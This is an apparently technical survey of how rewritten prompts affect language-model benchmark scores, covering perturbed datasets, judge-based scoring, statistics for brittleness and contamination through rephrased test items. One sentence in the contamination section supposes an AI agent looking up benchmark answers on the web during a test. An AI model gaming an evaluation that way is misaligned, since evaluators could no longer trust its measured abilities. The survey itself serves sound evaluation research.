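The researchers decided themselves whether to keep each edit to GSM8K and a set of instruction-following tasks, change its answer key or reject it. They kept a problem rewritten in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, because its numbers and relations were the same. They rejected one that replaced "blue birds" with "sprat birds", a made-up type, because nobody could tell whether those birds should count as blue. They also rejected an edit that added a ban on punctuation to an instruction banning capital letters, because the new instruction, though clear, was harder to follow.

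With the updated keys, negation changed the results on 12.8% of the GSM8K problems on average across five models, while no other type of edit changed more than 4%. Models often failed to account for the new premise. With the old keys, some of these failures would have counted as correct.

**Rewritten question-answer pairs.** Wang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, use GPT-4 to write both the new item and its answer. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. GPT-4 produced several new versions:

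| Change | New item | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers | 20 eggs, five eaten, four used for baking, the rest sold for $2.50 each | $27.50 |
| Different question | Weekly earnings if she uses two more eggs a day for an omelette | $98 |
| Extra step | Days needed to save $100 | 6 |

GPT-4 also checks each new answer. To guard against a checker that agrees too easily, another step creates a wrong answer to the same question. The system keeps an item only if the checker accepts the new answer and rejects the wrong one. This doesn't protect against a mistake that GPT-4 makes both when it writes the answer and when it checks it.

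The selection of items also affects the results. The system first discards every question that GPT-4 gets wrong, so GPT-4's original score is always 100%. If GPT-4 has a 95% chance of solving each remaining problem, it will score about 95% on a second attempt even with the same wording. Its fall from 100% to 93.1% on GSM8K is therefore partly a result of the selection. ChatGPT's original score was not fixed this way, and it fell from 92.0% to 73.1%. But some of the new questions require more steps, so this drop reflects added difficulty as well as brittleness.

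**Templates.** *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) avoids asking a language model for the new answer. It turns GSM8K problems into templates with variables for the names and numbers, and calculates the answer from the values drawn. The bakery problem could become "A bakery sold $x$ loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday", with the total given by

$$\text{answer} = x + \frac{x}{2}$$

With $x = 40$ the answer is 60, and with $x = 86$ it is 129. The template also needs conditions on $x$, because an odd value such as 41 would have the bakery selling 20.5 loaves on Tuesday, and a large value such as 7,386 would make the arithmetic harder than in the original. A mistake in the formula makes the answer to every variant wrong, but a person can check one formula more easily than a thousand answers.

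Templates work only when changing the values leaves the solution method the same. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), people instead edited difficult competition problems by hand and worked out the new answers. In the harder of its two sets, the original method no longer solves the problem. Edits in that set test whether a model notices that it needs a different method, so a drop in accuracy on them isn't evidence of sensitivity to surface wording.

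A programming benchmark usually stores tests rather than a reference solution. The scorer runs the program on several inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, so any working program passes, whatever its style.

A rewritten coding question has to match its tests. If the tests call a function named "count_words" and a paraphrase asks for a "word counter", a correct program may fail because its function has a different name. If the rewrite changes the task, the evaluator can change a reference program to match and run it to get the new expected outputs. The test inputs must also include cases where the old and new tasks give different results. For example, "count the positive numbers" and "count the numbers that are not negative" differ only when the list contains a zero.

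### Correct answers that the scorer rejects

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. The paper tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (elementary science), GPQA Diamond, NarrativeQA (questions about books and film scripts), MATH (competition mathematics) and SimpleQA.

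Each question appeared in 12 templates. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers), and requested answer format, but the questions and options stayed the same. The models ran without random sampling.

The researchers scored the models in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method took the option label the model rated most probable as its answer, which was possible only with the four open models. For NarrativeQA, it measured word overlap with the stored answer, so "Fifty years" got half credit when the stored answer was "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one.

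The alternative was an LLM judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. It received the question, the stored answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the stored answer. It was instructed to ignore any explanation and not to answer the question itself.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but this must be a mistake, because twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03. A range of 0.017 would be consistent with the reported standard deviation.

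Guessing would score 25%, and one of the templates suggests how a strong model could score that low. Under this template, the reply should begin "I have chosen option". The natural first word is therefore "I", so the probability of a bare "A" or "B" as the first word is a poor guide to which option the model would choose.

The scoring also affected the rankings. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings from each pair of templates using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

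| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not available | not available | 0.81 |

The middle column is the fair comparison. Adding three stronger commercial models widens the gaps between scores, which makes any ranking more stable. The GPQA rankings of the four open models still changed a good deal between templates.

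Scoring with the judge also reduced variation in an older model, so improvements in newer models do not fully explain the effect. Llama-2-7B's standard deviation fell from 0.141 with conventional scoring to 0.018 with the judge, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

### What the scoring does and does not explain

Hua and colleagues make a convincing case that comparing label probabilities can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to templates. But the judge may account for less of the improvement than they suggest. In the multiple-choice tests, they changed both the scorer and what it scored, because the conventional method used probabilities while the judge read the models' written answers. A simple program that looked for the chosen option in those answers might also have removed much of the variation. The MATH results support this, because a carefully designed program was as stable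 as the judge.

The human check also complicates the claim that sensitivity is mostly an artifact. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. For GPQA, the share was 48%.

People graded these answers, so a rigid scorer can't be the cause. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence that templates have little effect. That is fair for average accuracy, but the figure also shows considerable brittleness on individual questions. Gains and losses cancel out in the average, much as they do when evaluators paraphrase the questions.

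The study varied only the templates, so it can't show whether typos or new wording in the question cause real errors. A misspelled number can lead a model to solve a different problem, and no scorer should accept the result. But other transformations can cause the same kind of scoring error, as when the scorer misread GPT-5's French numbers on MGSM. Adding quotation marks greatly lowered the scores of some Llama and Qwen models, possibly for the same reason. Rescoring the saved responses to those prompts with a judge would show how many contained a correct answer in the wrong format. Rescoring Mizrahi and colleagues' BIG-bench responses the same way would show how much of the variation between instructions came from exact-match scoring.

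Whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Someone reading a chatbot's reply can see that "the second one, Mercury" means B. Software that expects a single letter can't use that reply, so it is a failure for the software's developer. An evaluator can report the share of responses in the required format separately from the share with a correct answer.

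### Using an LLM judge as the scorer

Judges make mistakes too. Hua and colleagues compared theirs with the majority view of the three students, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.98 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and SimpleQA, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The students also agreed less with one another on NarrativeQA, so kappa was lower there partly because its answers are open to interpretation.

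A judge can create the variation it is supposed to remove. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged Gemini's answers and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own. The task and the templates were the same, so the difference must come from the judging.

If the judge rejects a share $r$ of correct answers and accepts a share $w$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a\,(1 - r) + (1 - a)\,w$$

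As long as $r$ and $w$ are the same for the originals and the variants, these errors make the measured drop in accuracy slightly smaller than the true drop. For example, if true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, with $r = 0.03$ and $w = 0.05$, measured accuracy falls from 87.8% to 78.6%, a drop of 9.2 points instead of 10.

Error rates that differ between the original questions and the variants are more dangerous. If the variants' odd wording causes the judge to reject 6% of the correct answers to them, measured accuracy on the variants is 76.2% and the drop grows to 11.6 points. When a transformation preserves the meaning and leaves the options unchanged, the evaluator can avoid this by always giving the judge the original question. If the options have moved or the answer has changed, the judge needs the new version and the new key.

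A judge cannot correct an outdated answer key, because it is instructed to compare the response with the stored answer. If the stored answer to the modified varsity problem is still 17, a judge that follows its instructions will mark the correct answer, 7, as wrong.

To save money, the evaluator can run a strict program first and send the judge only the responses that the program did not accept. People should check a random sample of the judge's decisions, with equal numbers from the originals and the variants, to see whether its error rate differs between the two. They should also check some responses that the program accepted, since it may have found the right letter in a reply that went on to choose another option.

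## Measuring brittleness and its uncertainty

Scoring produces a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per item and one column per version of the text. Several measures can summarise this table, and they can give conflicting results.

### Five measures

Suppose a model answers four items in their original form and after four transformations (1 is right, 0 is wrong):

| Item | Original | Synonyms | New syntax | Padding | Typos |
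|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Let $y_{ij}$ be the result on item $i$ under transformation $j$, and $y_{i0}$ the result on the original item, for $N$ items and $K$ transformations. Let $A_j$ and $A_0$ be the corresponding accuracies over the $N$ items.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here | Question it answers |
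|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | $A_0 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j A_j$ | 0 points | How much accuracy do the rewrites cost on average? |
| Spread | $\max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$ | 50 points | How much does the score depend on the choice of transformation? |
| Worst-case accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{j \geq 1} y_{ij}$ | 25% | On what share of items does the model get every variant right? |
| Flip rate | $\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j} \lvert y_{ij} - y_{i0} \rvert$ | 12.5% | How often does a rewrite change the result on an item? |
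| Rank correlation | Kendall's $\tau$ or Spearman's $\rho$ | Needs several models | Do the models keep their order? |

The model's answer to item 3 becomes correct with new syntax, and its answer to item 2 becomes incorrect with typos. These are the only two flips among the 16 variants, so the mean drop is zero. The flip rate is the average of Otmakhova and colleagues' $U$ over the transformations.

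Worst-case accuracy can fall much further than accuracy under any one transformation. If padding causes new errors on a tenth of the items and typos cause new errors on a different tenth, each lowers accuracy by ten points, but worst-case accuracy falls by twenty. Worst-case accuracy also falls by chance as the evaluator adds variants. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each variant correctly will get all of four variants right on 66% of items, but all of ten right on only 35%.

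The spread has a similar problem, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as the number of scores grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 2.1 standard deviations for four transformations and 3.1 for ten. The standard deviation is better for comparing studies with different numbers of transformations.

### Paired comparisons

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 original items correctly. After a rewrite, 60 items go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right:

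| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 740 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, a drop of 2 points, and the flip rate is 10%. To find out how precise the 2 points are, let $b$ be the number of items that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went the other way. The standard error of the drop, which says how much it would typically vary if the evaluator drew another set of items, is

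$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{100 - 0.4}}{1{,}000} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}$$

The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either side, or 0.04 to 3.96 points. An evaluator who treats the originals and variants as two unrelated tests would instead calculate

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

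That interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6, so the drop looks like it could easily be due to chance. Pairing gives a smaller error because a hard question is usually hard in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out when each item is compared with itself. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 3,300 items to reach the same precision.

McNemar's test uses only the items that flipped and asks whether the two directions are equally common. Its statistic is

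$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{20^2}{100} = 4$$

This gives a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. An exact version of the test, which treats each flip as a coin toss, gives 0.057. The drop's statistical significance is therefore borderline, and the evaluator shouldn't put much weight on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls.

McNemar's test checks for an average change in accuracy, so a model can be unstable and still produce a high p-value. If rewriting 1,000 items turned 200 correct answers wrong and 200 wrong answers correct, $\chi^2$ would be zero even though 40% of the results changed. The flip rate therefore has to be reported with the test.

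Romanou and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. Of 83,870 questions, 3,413 were answered correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 only without it, which gives a $\chi^2$ of 788. The total probably counts each question up to four times, once as the original and once for each of three kinds of noise. McNemar's test assumes independent questions, so the statistic overstates the evidence. But even if four versions of a question were no more informative than one, $\chi^2$ would still be near 200.

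Testing many transformations also produces false alarms. With 15 independent tests at the 0.05 level, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear significant when none has any effect. A simple, conservative correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0033.

To claim that model A is more brittle than model B, an evaluator has to compare their drops directly. For each item, calculate

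$$d_i = (o_{A,i} - m_{A,i}) - (o_{B,i} - m_{B,i})$$

where $o$ and $m$ are the results on the original and the variant. The average of $d_i$ is the difference between the two drops, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$. It isn't enough that A's drop is statistically significant and B's is not, because a drop of 2.1 points and one of 1.8 could fall on either side of the threshold.

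### Several variants of the same item

How much less information ten variants of 1,000 items provide than 10,000 separate items depends on $r$, the correlation between results on two variants of the same item. The standard error of average accuracy $A$ is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{NK}\,\big(1 + (K-1)\,r\big)}$$

With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.4 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it is. The 10,000 correlated results give the same precision as about 1,370 independent ones.

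The simplest remedy is to average the scores on each item's variants, then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. For more complicated measures, an evaluator can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Zhang and colleagues drew questions at random with replacement and kept every response to each question they drew. They recalculated their measures on 1,000 of these samples and used the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval.

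What to resample depends on what the result is meant to generalise to. Zhang and colleagues' intervals show how the results might change with other questions, but not with other filler, because every sample uses the same ten contexts. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues resampled whole benchmarks, so their intervals show how the average drop might change with a different selection of benchmarks. Those intervals are rough because there were only six benchmarks to draw from.

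Questions can also be clustered, for example when several are about the same Wikipedia passage or clinical case. The evaluator should then resample the passages or cases.

### Separating random decoding from the effect of the rewrite

A model that samples its words at random can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even when the prompt is identical. If it has an 80% chance of answering correctly, then 32% of the time, one of two responses to the same wording will be right and the other wrong. An evaluator who collects one response to the original and one to a variant could mistake all of this variation for brittleness.

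Turning off random sampling reduces variation between runs, but Romanou and colleagues note that some can remain, particularly in models that run on a company's servers. The evaluator therefore needs to collect repeated responses to at least a sample of the prompts.

With two responses to each version, the correction is simple. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the model's chances of success on the original and the variant. The expected flip rate between them is $c_0(1-c_1) + c_1(1-c_0)$, and between two responses to the same version it is $2c_0(1-c_0)$ or $2c_1(1-c_1)$. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

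$$\text{excess flips} = (c_0 - c_1)^2$$

Suppose a rewrite lowers a model's chance of success from 90% to 40%. The outcomes of one run on the original and one on the variant will then differ 58% of the time. Outcomes will differ 18% of the time between two runs on the original and 48% between two runs on the variant, for an average of 33%. The excess is 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 drop in the chance of success. If the rewrite has no effect, the excess is zero, however random the model is.

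Measures without such a simple formula need a noise floor, an estimate of the value they would have if the rewrite had no effect. Zhang and colleagues needed one for instability (the average size of an item's change, in either direction) and worst-tail degradation (the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of items). Chance alone makes both greater than zero, because random gains and losses both add to instability, and some items will do worse by chance.

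They estimated the floor from 20 responses to each question without filler:

1. Draw responses with replacement from these 20 to make a pretend baseline, and draw ten more groups to stand in for the ten filler contexts.
2. Calculate both measures as if the ten groups were real results with filler. Any change is due to chance, because all the responses came from the same prompt.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and average the results to get the noise floor.
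4. Subtract the floor from the value observed with real filler.

They also measured worst-tail degradation a second way. They split the responses into two halves, used one to find the worst-affected items, and measured the loss on those items in the other. An item selected by chance in the first half will usually not show as large a loss in the second. They then swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits.

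Their results on GPQA show how much of the raw values can be noise (all figures in percentage points):

| Model | Instability observed | Noise floor | Worst-tail observed | Noise floor | Worst-tail from split halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.5 | 5.5 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.6 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 18.1 | 10.1 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 61.7 |

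Chance could account for four fifths of gpt-oss-120b's observed instability but less than a fifth of Mistral's. The 95% interval for gpt-oss-120b's split-half estimate runs from 1.7 to 20.9 points, so the true damage to its worst-affected items could be small or large.

Subtracting the floor is an approximation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On GPQA, it gives values 1.6 to 8.5 points lower than the split-half method for all eight models. One reason may be that noise adds less to the measurement where filler has a strong effect. If an item's true chance of success falls by 60 points, noise is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it, so subtracting the full floor removes too much.

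### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench includes a measure of how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Romanou and colleagues start from the law of total variance. If $Y$ is the result (1 or 0) on a randomly chosen variant of a randomly chosen item, then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{items}}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{item}]\big)}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{items}}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid \text{item})\big]}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

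The item part measures how much items differ in difficulty for the model, and the prompt part how much results vary between versions of the same item. To see why the two add up, let $p_i$ be the share of item $i$'s variants that the model gets right, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so

$$V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2 - \bar p^2$$

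$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \bar p - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2$$

The sums of squares cancel, leaving $\bar p - \bar p^2$, or $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is the total variance.

In the four-item example, the variants give the patterns 1111, 1110, 0100 and 0000:

| Pattern | $p_i$ | $(p_i - \bar p)^2$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 1110 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
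| 0100 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0000 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.094 |

The parts add up to 0.25. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the prompt part divided by the total, which here is 0.094 / 0.25, or 37.5%.

That figure describes only these four variants. Four results give a noisy estimate of an item's difficulty, and the noise makes the items look more different than they are. To generalise to other variants of the same kind, an evaluator can multiply the prompt part by $K/(K-1)$ and subtract the increase from the item part. In this example both become 0.125, and the score rises to 50%. The correction is small with 15 variants but not with four.

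Romanou and colleagues report that the prompt accounts for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It accounts for over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominate on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC.

A very reliable model can have a brittleness score of about 50%. Suppose a model always answers 96 of 100 items correctly and gets the other four right on half of their variants. Its accuracy is 98%, so its total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The prompt part is 4 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.01, so the brittleness score is 0.01 / 0.0196 = 51%. A second model always gets 48 items right and 48 wrong, and gets the other four right on half of their variants. Its prompt part is also 0.01, but its total variance is 0.25, so its score is only 4%. The two models are equally sensitive to wording. The first has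 a higher score because its items hardly differ in difficulty, which makes its total variance smaller.

Guessing also raises the brittleness score. A model that picks one of four options at random has the same 25% chance on every item, so there is no real difference between items and its score is 100%. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, meaning many models have become about equally good at the questions. This is plausible for MMLU but less convincing for GPQA, where much newer models scored only 51% to 70% without reasoning in the filler experiments. Guessing on difficult questions may be a better explanation for GPQA.

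The prompt part is more informative than the share. Doubling it gives the probability that two randomly drawn results for the same item disagree, which is 2% in both of the 100-item examples.

The prompt part also includes any random variation between runs, because Romanou and colleagues collected one response per variant. They therefore describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the rewrites. With repeated responses, the variance has three parts:

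$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{run}}$$

The random guesser's variance would then all be in the run part, where it belongs.

Splitting the prompt part of the variance further can show whether some transformations are harder overall or whether items react differently to them. Romanou and colleagues model the variants as separate draws within each item, but Brittlebench applies the same transformations to every item, so the results form a complete grid that allows this split. In the four-item example, the four accuracies (50%, 75%, 50% and 25%) have a variance of 0.031, which is a third of the prompt part and reflects some transformations being harder overall. The remaining 0.063 comes from items reacting differently. A large overall effect may have a simple cause, such as quotation marks that lead a model to ignore the answer format.

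The score also rises if the evaluator picks harsher transformations, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same transformations. It does not count changes from one wrong answer to another, so it understates how much the responses vary.

### Rankings

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d$ between each model's ranks in two rankings of $n$ models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

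If two neighbours among six models swap places, $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.94 and Kendall's $\tau$ to 0.87.

Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each transformation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. When the prompt had no worked examples, line breaks around the prompt disturbed the rankings most (an average rank correlation $\rho$ of 0.63) and spaces around punctuation disturbed them least (0.91). Typos gave 0.82, about the value that results when three separate pairs of neighbouring models swap places. With worked examples in the prompt, the rankings were more stable, and $\rho$ for typos rose to 0.95.

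The 63% counts any change in order, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The order is much more stable when scores are averaged over the six benchmarks. Without worked examples, nine of the 15 transformations leave the order of the average scores unchanged, and each of the other six swaps one pair of adjacent models. Four of those six swaps are between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were only 1.7 points apart before the transformations. The averages would support choosing Qwen3-32B over either Llama model under every transformation, but they provide little evidence about which Llama model is better.

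Some rank changes would happen even without rewriting, because two equally good models will swap places about half the time on a new sample of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured this effect for prompts rather than models. They wrote 20 instructions for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, and ranked them on random sets of 50, 100 or 200 questions. They repeated this with five seeds, which changed only the choice of questions, for each of three small models (Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B).

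For Phi-3-mini on 200 GSM8K questions, the rank correlation $\rho$ between two seeds averaged 0.91, yet only two of the ten pairs of seeds agreed on the best instruction. For Mistral-7B on 200 MMLU questions, $\rho$ was 0.60 and each of the five seeds ranked a different instruction first. A high rank correlation can come mostly from agreement about which instructions are clearly bad. An evaluator who wants to choose one instruction should check how often different seeds rank the same one first.

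Du, Liang and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for how much the score varies. They compared this with choosing by the average alone, each time using four seeds to choose the instruction and the fifth to test it. The results support the method only weakly. Accuracy rose in six of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, fell in four and stayed the same in eight. The biggest gain was for Qwen on 50 GSM8K questions, from 22.8% to 31.2%, but accuracy there varied by about 13 points between seeds.

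For a leaderboard, an evaluator can resample the items a thousand times, rerank the models each time and report how often each model scores above the one ranked below it. If A leads B in 97% of the samples on the original items and 96% on the variants, rewriting the items has not changed the conclusion that A leads B.

### How many variants are enough

The number of variants an evaluator needs depends on what is being varied and which measure matters.

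When each question has its own rewording, the standard error of the average accuracy over variants is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}/K}{N}}$$

With 1,000 items, an item variance of 0.12 and a prompt variance of 0.04, one variant per item gives a standard error of 1.26 points, and ten variants reduce it only to 1.11. Adding items is therefore better than adding variants for estimating how the model would do on similar questions. But if the evaluator only wants the average over possible wordings of these 1,000 items, the item variance does not contribute to the error, and the standard error is 0.63 points with one variant per item and 0.20 with ten.

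Adding items doesn't help with a reworded instruction, which all of them share. If accuracy varies between instructions with a standard deviation of $s$ points, then estimating the average to within $h$ points, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$K = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{h}\right)^2$$

instructions. For $s = 5$ and $h = 2$, that is 24. If $s$ is 1, a single instruction is enough. The evaluator can estimate $s$ from a pilot with ten or so instructions and then decide whether to write more.

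*ReliableEval* (2025) turns this idea into a general procedure. It treats a model's score as a random quantity that varies across all meaning-preserving versions of the prompt. It estimates properties such as the score's mean and variance, then uses them to calculate how many resampled prompts a meaningful result requires. Its tests found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were substantially sensitive to these changes in the prompt.

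Finding rare failures takes many more variants. If a model fails an item under 5% of its wordings, ten random variants have a 40% chance of including at least one failure, and a 95% chance requires 59 variants. Checking that many variants of every item by hand is rarely practical.

PromptEval, a method from 2024, reduces the number of model calls needed to test many templates. It runs a small part of the grid of templates and items, then estimates the rest from patterns across both. On MMLU, it could estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates with as many model calls as two ordinary evaluations. This is useful for finding the median score or the bottom 5%. It is less suited to finding a particular item that a model fails under one wording, because the method relies on what templates and items have in common.

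### Comparing responses without an answer key

All these measures require knowing which responses are correct. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's response to a rewritten prompt with its response to the original. Its framework, SAGO, could therefore be used for open-ended tasks with no single correct answer.

They changed the tone of each prompt from insulting to extremely polite, added stray spaces, punctuation and capital letters, and made the prompt shorter or longer. For one measure of similarity, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change between the original and variant $j$ of prompt $i$, scaled so that its size is at most 1. The instability of a prompt is the root mean square of these changes:

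$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \Delta_{ij}^2}$$

Squaring stops positive and negative changes from cancelling and gives large changes extra weight. The model's score is the average of $s_i$ over all prompts, and a score of zero means nothing changed. SAGO calculates separate scores for the wording of the response, its meaning, the model's confidence, the model's internal activity and whether the response copies the style of the prompt. Some of these scores are unavailable for closed models.

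Omar and colleagues tested eleven models, with random sampling turned off. The scores for three commercial models show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Model | Change in wording (BLEU) | Change in meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 |

Gemini looks the most stable by BLEU, which measures word overlap, while GPT-5.4 looks the most stable by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context.

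BLEU penalises harmless rewording. "Mercury is closest to the Sun" and "The planet nearest the Sun is Mercury" share few phrases but give the same answer. BLEU can also miss a serious change, since replacing "Mercury" with "Venus" in a long paragraph leaves nearly all the text intact. Omar and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and include BERTScore for that reason, but BERTScore may also miss a single wrong name. Neither measure shows whether a stable answer is correct, nor do CheckList's invariance tests.

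All eleven models had BLEU scores significantly above 0.05, the level that Omar and colleagues treat as negligible. This isn't surprising, because paragraph-long answers can vary in wording in many harmless ways. The study also has no noise floor. Sending the original prompt twice would show how much the commercial models' responses vary without any rewrite.

The sample is small, with 16 prompts from each of six datasets. Omar and colleagues chose this number after testing samples of 4 to 128 prompts from TruthfulQA, where the uncertainty in five of their six measures levelled off by 16. They note that detecting rare failures may require more prompts. If a failure affects 5% of prompts, a set of 16 has a 44% chance of including no affected prompts.

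Small samples also make it hard to compare datasets. Gemini's BLEU score was 0.226 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and 0.411 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The gap of 0.185 has a standard error of about 0.10 if the two sets of prompts are independent, so it could be due to chance. Omar and colleagues conclude that a model's stability depends on the subject and that the choice of dataset can reverse rankings. That may be true, but 16 prompts per dataset are too few to establish differences of this size.

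## Using rewritten questions against contamination

Rewriting a leaked benchmark question may not remove the advantage of having trained on it, depending on what the model learned from the leak.

### What a model learns from a leaked question

Suppose that the planet question and the bakery problem both leaked. A model could have learned three different things from them:

| What the model learned | Example | Rewrites that remove the advantage | Rewrites that leave it |
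|---|---|---|---|
| The exact string | "B" comes after the text of the planet question | Shuffling the options, and often rewording | Changes too small to disturb the match |
| The link between a question and its answer | The problem about the bakery's loaves has the answer 60 | Changing the numbers | Rewording, typos, padding and perhaps translation |
| The fact or the method | Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun | Asking about a different fact | Anything that keeps the question the same |

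Surface changes only prevent a model from relying on its memory of the exact string. A model that has memorised 60 as the answer to the bakery problem can still recognise the problem by its content and give that answer.

Learned facts are harder to classify, because a model that learned a fact about Mercury from a leaked test knows it as well as one that learned it from an astronomy book. But a thousand benchmark questions are meant to be a sample of a much larger field, so if a model learned those particular facts, its score will overstate its knowledge of the field. A rewritten question can't reveal this because it tests the same fact.

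In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) consider a score contaminated if the model reached it by a route other than the ability the test claims to measure. They count a leaked item as direct contamination even if it leaked in paraphrase or translation. They also include benchmarks that never leaked, such as a private medical test written from published case reports in the model's training data. Rewording the test would not help in that case, and it would do little against an AI agent that looks up the answers on the web during the test.

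### Training on reworded test items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* how easily memorised answers carry over from one wording to another. They had a language model reword the test items and kept only the versions that a standard check for shared word sequences did not flag as copies. They then trained models on these versions and tested them on the original items.

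| Model and test | Before training | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

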